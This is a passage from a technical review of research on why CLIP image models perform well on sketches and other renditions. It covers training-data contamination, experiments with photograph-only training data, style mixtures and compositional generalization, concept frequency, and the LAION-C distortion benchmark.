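β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness becomes the distance above the plane.

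For LAION they needed a labelled test set, which LAION does not have. They searched the captions in a 15-million-image sample for the names of ImageNet classes, kept images that matched exactly one class, and set aside 50 images for each of 408 classes. Then they fitted the plane to 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two. For comparison, they also fitted a single line to the same 107 models. The table gives the average prediction error and the average effective robustness of the LAION models, all in percentage points:

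| Test set | Error, ImageNet only | Error, both references | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 7.90 | 2.10 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.23 | 1.32 | 9.48 | −0.65 |

With both references, the LAION models are no more robust than expected. R², the share of the variation between models that the fit explains, rises from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R.

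The plane was fitted partly to the LAION models, so one would expect them to lie fairly close to it. For a better test, Shi and colleagues used models that were not part of the fit, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-400M. These have the same architecture as the retrained models and nearly the same training data. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 38.9 points with one reference to −1.3 with two. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, a modest gain that the plane does not explain. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers once the evaluation accounts for their training data.

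### How much of the 30 points survives?

The retrained models show the effect that Shi and colleagues describe. Adding ImageNet-Train to the sketch-pruned data raised accuracy from 61.55% to 68.34% on ImageNet-Val and from 43.22% to 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch. Yet by the rough line, the model's effective robustness fell from about 29 points to 26. Effective robustness evidently depends on how familiar a model is with ImageNet's photographs, so the 30 points do not measure only how well its features generalise.

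But the mismatch is probably too small to account for the whole lead. On the rough line, an ImageNet model would need about 87% on ImageNet-Val to score 44.78% on sketches. For the lead to be entirely an artefact of the reference, the sketch-pruned model's ImageNet-Val score would have to understate its ability with photographs by almost 19 points. The model has already been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and gained only about 7 points from it.

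CLIP's lead on renditions also appears in plain accuracy, without comparison to any line. The sketch-pruned model beats the ResNet-101 by 17 points on sketches while scoring 9 points lower on ImageNet-Val. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares plain accuracies and reports that the supervised models did better than CLIP on most shifted test sets, except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage on these two sets is therefore real, but claims about its general robustness depend much more on the choice of reference.

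The plane does not explain where that advantage comes from. It shows that models which do well on held-out LAION images also do well on sketches, but LAION contains many drawings, and Shi and colleagues describe no step that removed them from their test set. A model that has learned to recognise drawings would do better on both tests, so using LAION accuracy as a reference may subtract some of the ability being studied. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: the shifted test sets may be more familiar to models trained on web data than to standard classifiers.

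Their objection weakens the conclusion that CLIP learns more generalisable features from its large and varied data. Such features could produce a 30-point lead over ImageNet models, but so could familiarity with drawings. Nobody has placed the pruned models on the plane, which would require measuring their accuracy on a LAION test set.

The objection hardly affects the comparison between the pruned and unpruned CLIP models. They share an architecture, a training method and almost all their data, and they do about equally well on ImageNet-Val, so measuring the loss on sketches needs no line or plane. A reference is necessary only for turning that loss into a share of CLIP's advantage, and the share depends on which reference one chooses:

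| Reference for ImageNet-Sketch | Reference accuracy (%) | Lead of unpruned CLIP (points) | Share of the lead that pruning removes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues read it | 14 | 36.2 | 15 |
| Rough line through AlexNet and ResNet-101 | 19 | 31.2 | 17 |
| ResNet-101 itself | 27.58 | 22.6 | 24 |

The last row is a deliberately unfavourable comparison for CLIP, because the other network is much better on photographs. Even so, removing the look-alikes reduces CLIP's lead by only about a quarter. If the plane were the reference, CLIP would have almost no lead, but the sketch-pruned model would still classify 44.78% of the sketches correctly.

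Most of CLIP's accuracy on renditions must come from something other than look-alikes, and the drawings that remained after pruning are an obvious candidate. In their follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP models trained only on photographs lie much closer to the ImageNet line.

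## The drawings and paintings that stayed in the pruned data

After sketch-pruning, about 8.9 million LAION images still lay just inside the allowed distance of ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted such images, those above 90% of the similarity threshold, for all six test sets:

| Test set | Pruned LAION-200M | ImageNet-Train | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |
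| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet-Val | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |

The paper's text gives a range of 5 to 20 for the ratio, but its counts give a range of 4 to 68. The ratio is highest for the two sets of renditions, where CLIP also has its largest lead over ImageNet models. However, the counts don't show how many of these images are renditions, because the similarity measure doesn't separate style from content.

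### Sample and domain contamination

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. Sample contamination means the data contain near-copies of test images. Domain contamination means they contain other images in the test set's style, whatever their subject. If the test image is a pencil sketch of a guitar, a scan of the same sketch is sample contamination, while a pencil sketch of a lighthouse is domain contamination. The deletion rule removes the scan but will normally keep the lighthouse sketch.

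This distinction comes from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up paper released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. All five researchers from the first experiment worked on it with two new colleagues.

In the first paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered removing every sketch from LAION but decided against it. They would have needed a nearly perfect classifier, and they were not sure whether to count things like a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. The boundary is even less clear for ImageNet-A, whose images have no common style. The researchers therefore wrote of CLIP's accuracy on truly unfamiliar domains, "we do not analyze or claim to analyze this".

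### Sorting LAION by style

For the follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built such a classifier after all. They first labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 12,000 from the test sets as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by their texture. An image that keeps fine texture, such as fur or wood grain, counts as a photograph even if it is blurry or has a watermark. An image with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Images that combine the two, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, are ambiguous, as are images of mostly text.

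One researcher labelled the LAION images, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%. Labelling therefore requires judgement, but people can do it fairly consistently.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then chose one classifier to detect photographs and another to detect renditions, both based on CLIP ViT-L/14. If the two disagreed, the image counted as ambiguous. They ran the classifiers with default thresholds and again with strict ones, at which 98% of the images each classifier selected from a validation set were correct. The table gives the resulting make-up of three training sets (in per cent, with strict figures in brackets):

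| Training set | Photographs | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 60.74 (28.40) | 25.41 (63.70) | 13.86 (7.90) |
| Combined-pruned | 62.98 (29.58) | 25.18 (64.02) | 11.83 (6.40) |
| ImageNet-Train | 89.20 (36.00) | 9.62 (63.60) | 1.18 (0.40) |

After the combined deletion, renditions are still ten times as common in the LAION data as in ImageNet-Train. In absolute numbers the difference is much larger, about 22 million renditions compared with 15,000.

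Those 15,000 renditions seem to have little effect on ImageNet models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered ImageNet-Train down to about a million clear photographs and trained ResNet-50 networks on subsets of them. They found no significant difference between these networks and ones trained on random subsets of ImageNet-Train of the same size. ImageNet models are therefore a reasonable example of what a model can do with photographs alone.

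Mayilvahanan and colleagues also counted how many renditions each deletion had removed. The shares in the table below follow from their counts:

| Pruned set | Renditions removed | Renditions kept | Share kept (%) | Share kept, strict thresholds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch-pruned | 3,654,180 | 24,016,047 | 87 | 84 |
| R-pruned | 3,365,236 | 24,304,991 | 88 | 85 |
| Combined-pruned | 5,497,221 | 22,173,006 | 80 | 76 |

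About four fifths of the renditions remained even after the combined deletion. Fewer than half of the 12.4 million images it removed were renditions. Judging by how the make-up of the data changed, the rest were about 3.5 million ambiguous images and 3.2 million photographs. The follow-up describes the deleted images as near-duplicates of test images in content and style, but that can't be true of most of them.

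The actual number of remaining renditions may be much higher than 22 million. Of the 19,000 LAION images labelled by hand, 4,978 (26%) were renditions, whereas the classifiers estimated 14%. The classifiers probably undercount because an image counts as a rendition only when they agree.

### Training CLIP on photographs alone

To find out how much CLIP depends on renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict thresholds to extract two training sets from LAION-200M, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. They trained one ViT-B/32 from scratch on LAION-Natural and another on LAION-Rand, a random selection of 57 million images from LAION-200M. They also made the LAION-Mix sets, which are the same size, by replacing 13 or 16 million of the photographs with renditions.

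They tested the models on the six ImageNet test sets and on DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes of objects in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and very rough line drawings. Several of these test sets contain images in the wrong style. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, has some photographs, 49 in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore made cleaned versions with the strict classifiers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions (in per cent):

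| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs, standard tests | Renditions, standard tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Mix, 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Mix, 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| LAION-Rand | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

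The model trained on photographs scored 17.81% on the cleaned renditions, less than half the score of the model trained on random LAION images. It scored almost three points higher than that model on the cleaned photographs. So it had learned to recognise objects, but often failed to do so in drawings.

LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images that are plentiful in LAION-Rand, so comparing the two can't show which kind of image made the difference. The mixed sets isolate the effect of renditions because they contain only clear photographs and clear renditions. Replacing almost a quarter of the training photographs with 13 million renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned renditions to 40.78% and lowered accuracy on the cleaned photographs by less than a percentage point.

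The loss in accuracy hardly depended on the amount of data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between models trained on photographs and models trained on random images, using sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. Both models improved with more data, but on most of the cleaned rendition sets, the photograph-trained model had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the other model at every size.

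Some of what CLIP learns from photographs must be useful for renditions, because an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. In a further experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photograph sets of different sizes, and models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Still, adding renditions raised that accuracy much more efficiently than adding photographs.

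### Why the two deletions have such different effects

Sketch-pruning cost CLIP about a tenth of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Training on photographs alone cost it more than half of its accuracy on cleaned renditions:

| | Sketch-pruning | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, before and after | 201 million, 193 million | 57 million, 57 million |
| Share of renditions kept | 87% | almost none |
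| Test | ImageNet-Sketch | Seven cleaned rendition sets |
| Accuracy, before and after | 50.21%, 44.78% | 39.58%, 17.81% |
| Relative loss | 10.8% | 55% |

The difference between the tests slightly exaggerates the contrast. CLIP loses 55% on the cleaned versions of the seven sets and 46% on the standard versions. The cleaned versions leave out many real renditions along with the photographs. The cleaned ImageNet-R, for instance, has only 15,847 of the original 30,000 images, though people labelled 86% of a sample as renditions. The remaining images are the clearest renditions and probably the least like photographs, which makes them especially hard for a model that has never trained on a drawing.

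Most of the contrast must come from the number of renditions left in the training data. CLIP gains a lot from the first few million renditions and much less from later ones. In the mixed sets, the first 13 million raised accuracy on the cleaned tests by 23 points, and the next 3 million raised it by only 1.3. Combined-pruned has 22 million renditions and 118 million photographs, more of each than the mixed set with 13 million renditions, so a model trained on it still has plenty of drawings to learn from.

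The combined deletion removed a fifth of the renditions and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 12%. With so many renditions left, the drop should have been very small if all renditions were equally useful. Those that most resemble the test images apparently help more than the average rendition, presumably because they show the right objects as well as the right style. This fits the first paper's finding that look-alikes contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not the main factor.

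### What the follow-up overturns

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their new result "directly challenges" their earlier paper. They still accept its measurements, which showed that CLIP kept most of its accuracy when trained without the images that resembled the test sets. They now attribute that accuracy to the renditions that remained in the training data.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded from those measurements that CLIP learns more generalisable features from its large and varied data. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that they did not claim to analyse performance on unfamiliar domains. Sketches are not an unfamiliar style for a model trained on 24 million renditions, even if its training data contained no similar sketch of the same object. The 30-point lead over the ImageNet line on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore not evidence that CLIP copes with new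 styles.

The follow-up's abstract slightly overstates the opposite case when it calls CLIP's generalisation an "illusion". The experiments show that training on photographs helps somewhat with renditions, and the main text concludes only that CLIP generalises much less than researchers had assumed.

Diversity also remains part of the explanation, because renditions contribute to LAION's diversity. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) interpret the follow-up this way in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. In their view, removing everything except photographs reduces the variety of styles to a minimum, and the resulting loss shows that CLIP needs a mixture of styles. Neither deletion shows whether CLIP needs sketches of the tested objects or can manage with sketches of other objects.

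### Ambiguous images and small models

The strict thresholds that keep LAION-Natural clean also discard 64% of LAION-200M as ambiguous. Many of these images are ordinary photographs about which the classifiers were less confident, and most do not really mix two styles. At these thresholds, the photograph classifier found only 44% of the photographs in a LAION test set. LAION-Natural therefore contains the most obvious photographs, which may differ from the rest in ways other than style.

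Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to contain different mixtures of objects, and they did not control for this. The difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. If some of the tested classes were rare in LAION-Natural, the model trained on it would do badly on drawings of those classes for a reason unrelated to style, but it should also do badly on photographs of them. Its average accuracy on photographs is as good as that of the other models.

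LAION-Natural is not perfectly clean either. On the LAION test set, 95% of the images that the classifier selected as photographs were photographs, slightly below the target of 98%. That test set has equal numbers of photographs, renditions and ambiguous images, so the error rate should be lower in LAION itself, where photographs are more common. But even 1% of LAION-Natural is over half a million images, so some renditions may remain. Without them, the model would probably do even worse.

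The effect of the ambiguous images is less certain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect those with elements of both styles to be especially helpful, perhaps because a photograph of a painted mug, for example, shows how the two are related. The scores are consistent with this, since LAION-Rand does nearly as well on renditions as the mixed set, even though by the default thresholds it has only about 8 million renditions and the mixed set has 13 million. The follow-up does not include a model trained on photographs and ambiguous images together, which could show how much the ambiguous images contribute.

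All the models are ViT-B/32 networks trained on at most 57 million images, a small fraction of what larger CLIP models use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the ratio of 0.4 was stable from 4 to 57 million images. This is good evidence about the effect of adding data, but it doesn't show what happens with larger models. A large model trained on a billion photographs might still learn to recognize drawings better than these small models do.

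### A test with distortions that are rare on the web

Sorting millions of training images by style is laborious and only works for styles with reasonably clear boundaries. Researchers can instead change the test. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that current tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness because of domain contamination, and calls for harder tests that come closer to data CLIP has not seen.

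Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built such a test from artificial distortions. Two of them had also worked on the follow-up. Their starting point was ImageNet-C, an older test that adds noise, blur, bad weather or digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation photographs. These effects are common online, and Li and colleagues easily found examples of them in LAION. For LAION-C they designed six distortions that should be very rare:

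- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of matching colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws it in short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of it sideways and separates its colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so people can take it too. It has 273 photographs per class and over 130,000 distorted images in total.

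To check that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the mean and spread of their embeddings. Using CLIP embeddings, they found that the distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because covering most of an object with stickers would make it hard to recognise even if stickers were familiar.

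Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. They also had 19 people classify the images in a laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table shows some of the results (accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities):

| | All six | Glitched | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Stickers | Luminance | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
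| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 81.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H, trained on LAION | 57.3 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 88.2 | 64.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 36.4 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 19.2 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 20.8 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 |
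| Average human | 47.0 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 |

The best models now match or beat the best human on distortions they have probably never seen, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. The distorted images contain enough information for much higher scores. When Li and colleagues trained the large CLIP model further on 336,000 photographs with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%.

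A model can score well on LAION-C without recognising the object. At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. They also found that models and people tend to make different mistakes.

The results suggest that familiarity with the test's style does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. Even the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION beats the ResNet-50 by more than 16 points. But that ViT-B/32 was also trained on labelled ImageNet photographs after the web data, and the two networks differ in architecture. EfficientNet-B3, a newer network trained only on ImageNet, scores 33.2%, 3 points below the ViT-B/32. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of web data from that of a better network or training method. Testing the CLIP models trained on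 LAION-Natural and LAION-Mix on the same images would keep the network and training method fixed and show whether training on drawings also helps with distortions that resemble neither drawings nor ordinary photographs.

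## Whether sketches of other objects and frequent concepts explain the rest

If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketch-pruning removed very similar sketches of dogs from LAION but kept sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can combine what it learns from these remaining images to recognise a sketched dog. Researchers call it compositional generalization when a model recognises a combination after seeing its parts only in other combinations.

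The pruned models can't settle the question because the pruning rule also left many sketches of dogs in the training data. A clean test needs training data with no sketches of dogs.

### Training on controlled mixtures of styles

Kempf and colleagues built such training sets. They started with ImageNet-Captions, the ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text, and added images from DomainNet, whose 345 classes appear in six styles. They chose 15 of the classes for testing, including banana, lion, penguin and saxophone. Every training set had photographs of these 15 classes. They tested CLIP on sketches of these classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers.

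DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers generated them from templates. About half the captions named the style ("a sketch of a lion") and the rest used a neutral word ("an image of a lion"). The researchers kept the training sets at similar sizes and used a ResNet-50 as CLIP's image encoder.

The table gives accuracy (in per cent) on sketches of the 15 classes. Its first two rows cover the paper's four main mixtures. The other styles are clip art, paintings, infographics and quickdraw (DomainNet's very rough line drawings).

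| Sketches in the training data | With photographs | With photographs and four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Of the other 330 classes | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Of objects outside the 345 classes | 27.1 | 36.9 |
| Of all 345 classes | 50.3 | 44.3 |

The middle column comes closest to testing the question about cats and dogs. When CLIP trained on photographs of lions and sketches of objects outside the 345 classes, it scored 27.1%, compared with 19.5% without any sketches. This 7.6-point gain is a quarter of the gain it made when it also trained on sketches of the tested classes. CLIP can therefore recombine objects and styles, but only weakly.

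Adding the other styles raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points in the first three rows. These styles covered all 345 classes, so CLIP had seen lions in clip art and paintings. Some of the gain may come from the similarity between clip-art lions and sketched ones. When the researchers added the styles one at a time, clip art and paintings raised accuracy on sketches a lot, while infographics and quickdraw made little difference or slightly lowered it. In the last row, the other styles lowered accuracy, probably because they replaced some sketches in a training set of fixed size.

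Kempf and colleagues conclude that a variety of styles is essential for generalization, but their results support this mainly for sketches and clip art. When they tested on clip art, adding the other styles to the photographs raised accuracy from 20.3% to 27.4%. On paintings, it barely changed accuracy (34.1% and 33.8%), perhaps because paintings look much like photographs.

### Why sketches of other objects may not help

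Adding sketches of 330 other classes did not raise CLIP's accuracy on the 15 tested classes, with or without the other styles. The drops in the table are within about two points and could be chance, but the lack of any benefit is surprising, because one would expect the added sketches to teach CLIP how pencil lines represent objects.

Every sketch in CLIP's training data showed one of the 330 classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP therefore learned a shortcut, treating the sketch style as evidence that an image belonged to one of those classes. Such a model might label a sketched lion as a dog because it has seen sketched dogs but no sketched lions.

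The researchers tested this by replacing the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that have no counterpart in DomainNet. The shortcut then points to classes that are not possible answers, so it should do less harm. Accuracy rose by about 8 points without the other styles and 9 with them.

The replacement may also have helped by adding variety, since sketches of the 550 ImageNet classes with no DomainNet counterpart are more varied than sketches of 330 classes. A further experiment separates the two explanations better. The researchers kept the ImageNet sketches in the training data, added sketches of the 330 classes, and then removed those classes in stages. Accuracy rose at most stages, even though the sketches became less varied. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels showed the same weakness, so captions are not needed to produce it.

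### Shared features and the failure on quickdraw

Quickdraw was the extreme case. With all the other styles in its training data, CLIP recognised 50.7% of quickdraw images from classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% from the 15 classes it had not seen that way. It had clearly learned something about quickdraw, but could not apply it to those 15 classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because naming the style might encourage CLIP to separate quickdraw images from images in other styles. They trained another model with only neutral captions. Its embeddings of quickdraw images were closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes stayed near zero (0.7%).

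They then estimated which neurons in the image encoder most affected the answer for each class and style, and how those neurons influenced one another. They compared these networks of neurons between pairs of styles, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.218 when one of the styles was quickdraw and 0.268 when neither was. The researchers infer that CLIP processes quickdraw sketches partly along a separate path, which works for classes it was trained on in that style but can't use what CLIP learned about lions from photographs.

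The researchers also analyzed the final embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an embedding down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared the most important features of the same class in different styles. Adding other styles to the training data increased the overlap between these features by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches, the two styles on which accuracy had also improved.

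This evidence fits the idea that recombination requires shared features, but it is correlational because the researchers measured sharing without changing it directly. Quickdraw images also contain very little detail, which could cause both the separate processing and the failure. They are difficult for other methods too. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), classifiers trained on photographs and generated images improved considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches but little on quickdraw.

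### How a model could recombine objects and styles

Recombination would be easy if an embedding were the sum of one vector for the object and another for the style. The embedding of a sketched dog would then follow from three familiar ones:

v(dog, sketch) = v(dog, photo) + v(cat, sketch) − v(cat, photo).

If an image's embedding is the sum of an object vector and a style vector, subtracting the embedding of a photographed cat from that of a sketched cat leaves the difference between the two styles. Adding this difference to the embedding of a photographed dog gives that of a sketched dog. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove a general version in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* for two properties with n values each. If embeddings are exactly such sums and the vectors are otherwise independent, a classifier that has seen each value in just two combinations can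 recognise all the other combinations.

Real networks have to learn such a structure first. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on simple images with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, and varied how many combinations the training data covered. Embeddings became nearly additive only when the data covered more than about 75% of the combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90% on most datasets. Using four times as many images of the same few combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. OpenAI's CLIP only partly had this additive structure.

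*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. For a fixed number of training images, more varied combinations helped more than extra examples of each one.

If CLIP learns in the same way, the variety of objects drawn in LAION may matter more than the number of drawings. That could help explain why sketch-pruning did so little damage. Pruning reduced the number of drawings but probably eliminated few pairings of object and style, though nobody has counted them.

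### What the small mixtures suggest about LAION

Kempf and colleagues compare sketch-pruning with their best case, in which the training data include many styles but sketches only of objects outside the test. In that case, leaving out sketches of the tested classes lowered accuracy from 44.3% to 36.9%, a relative drop of 17%. Sketch-pruning lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 11%. They suggest that recombination could be the main reason CLIP stayed accurate, but say that other factors still need to be ruled out.

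The comparison shows that recombination could produce a loss as small as the one observed, but not that recombination was the cause. The pruned LAION data still had 87% of their renditions, some of which showed the tested classes, so CLIP may instead have learned to recognise sketched dogs from the remaining sketches of dogs.

Recombination could also be harder in LAION than in the best case, because many of the drawings left after pruning show objects from the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-Sketch. If the shortcut operates in LAION too, classes that lost most of their sketches should often be mistaken for classes that kept theirs. In this respect, the pruned data fall between the second and third rows of the table.

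The effects also changed when Kempf and colleagues used larger sets of web images in place of ImageNet-Captions. The table shows accuracy on sketches for three starting datasets (in per cent):

| Starting dataset | No additions | Other styles added | Sketches of the 330 classes added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 19.6 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| CC3M | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
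| CC12M | 48.3 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

The gain from adding other styles fell from 12 points to 3. The researchers attribute this partly to the smaller share of DomainNet images in the mixture and partly to the sketches and clip art already in CC12M. But adding sketches of the 330 classes to CC12M lowered accuracy by almost 7 points, so the apparent shortcut persisted even with about 10 million training images.

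This experiment differs from the LAION experiment in other ways. The vision transformer most like ViT-B/32 reached only 8.3% on sketches, even with the best of the four mixtures, though the mixtures ranked in a broadly similar order. Template captions also tie class names to pictures far more cleanly than web captions do. The researchers expect their findings to hold for larger datasets but did not have the computing power to check.

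### Accuracy and concept frequency

CLIP also has to learn the object itself. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in the training data. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training examples where the caption contained its name and an image-tagging network found it in the picture.

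Across ten CLIP models and four training sets, average accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency).

If b were 10 points (an invented figure), each tenfold increase in examples would raise accuracy by 10 points. A concept with 10,000 examples would score 10 points higher than one with 1,000, and gaining another 10 points would require 100,000 examples.

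The link between concept frequency and accuracy could have been a by-product of similarity, because common concepts are also more likely to have images close to the test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used near-pruning to remove the 50 million images in LAION-200M most similar to the test images, then retrained a ViT-B/32 on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply overall, but it still increased linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency.

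This shows that frequency matters beyond the closest matches, but the control is narrow. The main text describes the deleted images as those most similar to the test sets, but according to the appendix, they were ranked only by similarity to ImageNet-Val. The evaluation covered 17 classification datasets, and close matches to the other 16 could easily have stayed in the training data. The deletion also targeted images similar to ordinary photographs rather than to sketches.

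Frequency alone can't explain CLIP's advantage on sketches. ImageNet models and CLIP models trained only on photographs do badly on drawings, even though their training data includes plenty of pictures of the tested objects. The count used by Udandarao and colleagues combines photographs and drawings of a guitar, so it can't show which kind of image CLIP needs. The count is better suited to explaining why CLIP recognises guitars more reliably than objects that are rare on the web.

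### Combinations of objects that CLIP has not seen

If CLIP learns about each object separately, how often single objects appear in its training data should predict how well it handles new combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), using two collections of captioned photographs. CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the reverse. For each model, the researchers selected test examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data but never all together.

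They summarised the frequencies f₁, …, fₙ of the objects in an example by their geometric mean,

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n).

Two objects with frequencies of 100 and 1,000,000 have a geometric mean of 10,000, far below their ordinary average of about 500,000. One rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean a lot, which reflects the idea that CLIP has to recognise every object to find the right match.

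The geometric mean predicted success well for both new and familiar combinations. CLIP did about equally well on both when searching for photographs, but slightly worse on the new ones when searching for captions. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects independently and can recombine them.

The standard for "new" is loose here, because an example with five objects counts as new even if CLIP has seen every pair of them. Wiedemer and colleagues also studied only objects, since style is harder to detect automatically. When a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, CLIP can recognise each from its own part of the picture. Combining a dog with a sketch style seems harder, because the style changes how the dog itself looks.

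Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that familiar pairings do matter, even for objects. They measured how often two words appear together in LAION-400M captions, relative to chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Dividing a pair's frequency by the frequencies of its single words separates unusual pairings from those that are rare because their words are rare. The researchers then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of images with the lowest values of this ratio than on the 5% with the highest. The gap was 13.4 points for the largest of four models.

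Some of that gap could come from the image generator, which may also draw unusual pairings badly. But pasting a small picture of an unrelated object onto real ImageNet photographs had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by up to 10 points. The two studies suggest that CLIP can handle unfamiliar combinations, though not as well as familiar ones.

### The 2026 study of video retrieval

In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (November 2026), Guo and Wray found a much larger penalty for new combinations in EgoVLPv2, a model that matches text with video from head-mounted cameras. They counted verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs such as "cut onion" in its training data, then tested it on kitchen videos.

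The model searched for videos matching a description. Its mean average precision, which is higher when the right videos rank nearer the top, was 24.3 out of 100 for verb-noun pairs it had seen in training. It scored 14.9 for new pairs of familiar words, no better than when the verb or the noun itself was new (15.0).

For familiar pairs, the researchers used a regression to separate the frequency of the pair from the frequencies of its two words. Pair frequency predicted the score in all four versions of the test. Adding it to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 7% to 20% in one version, but only from 1.2% to 2.5% in another.

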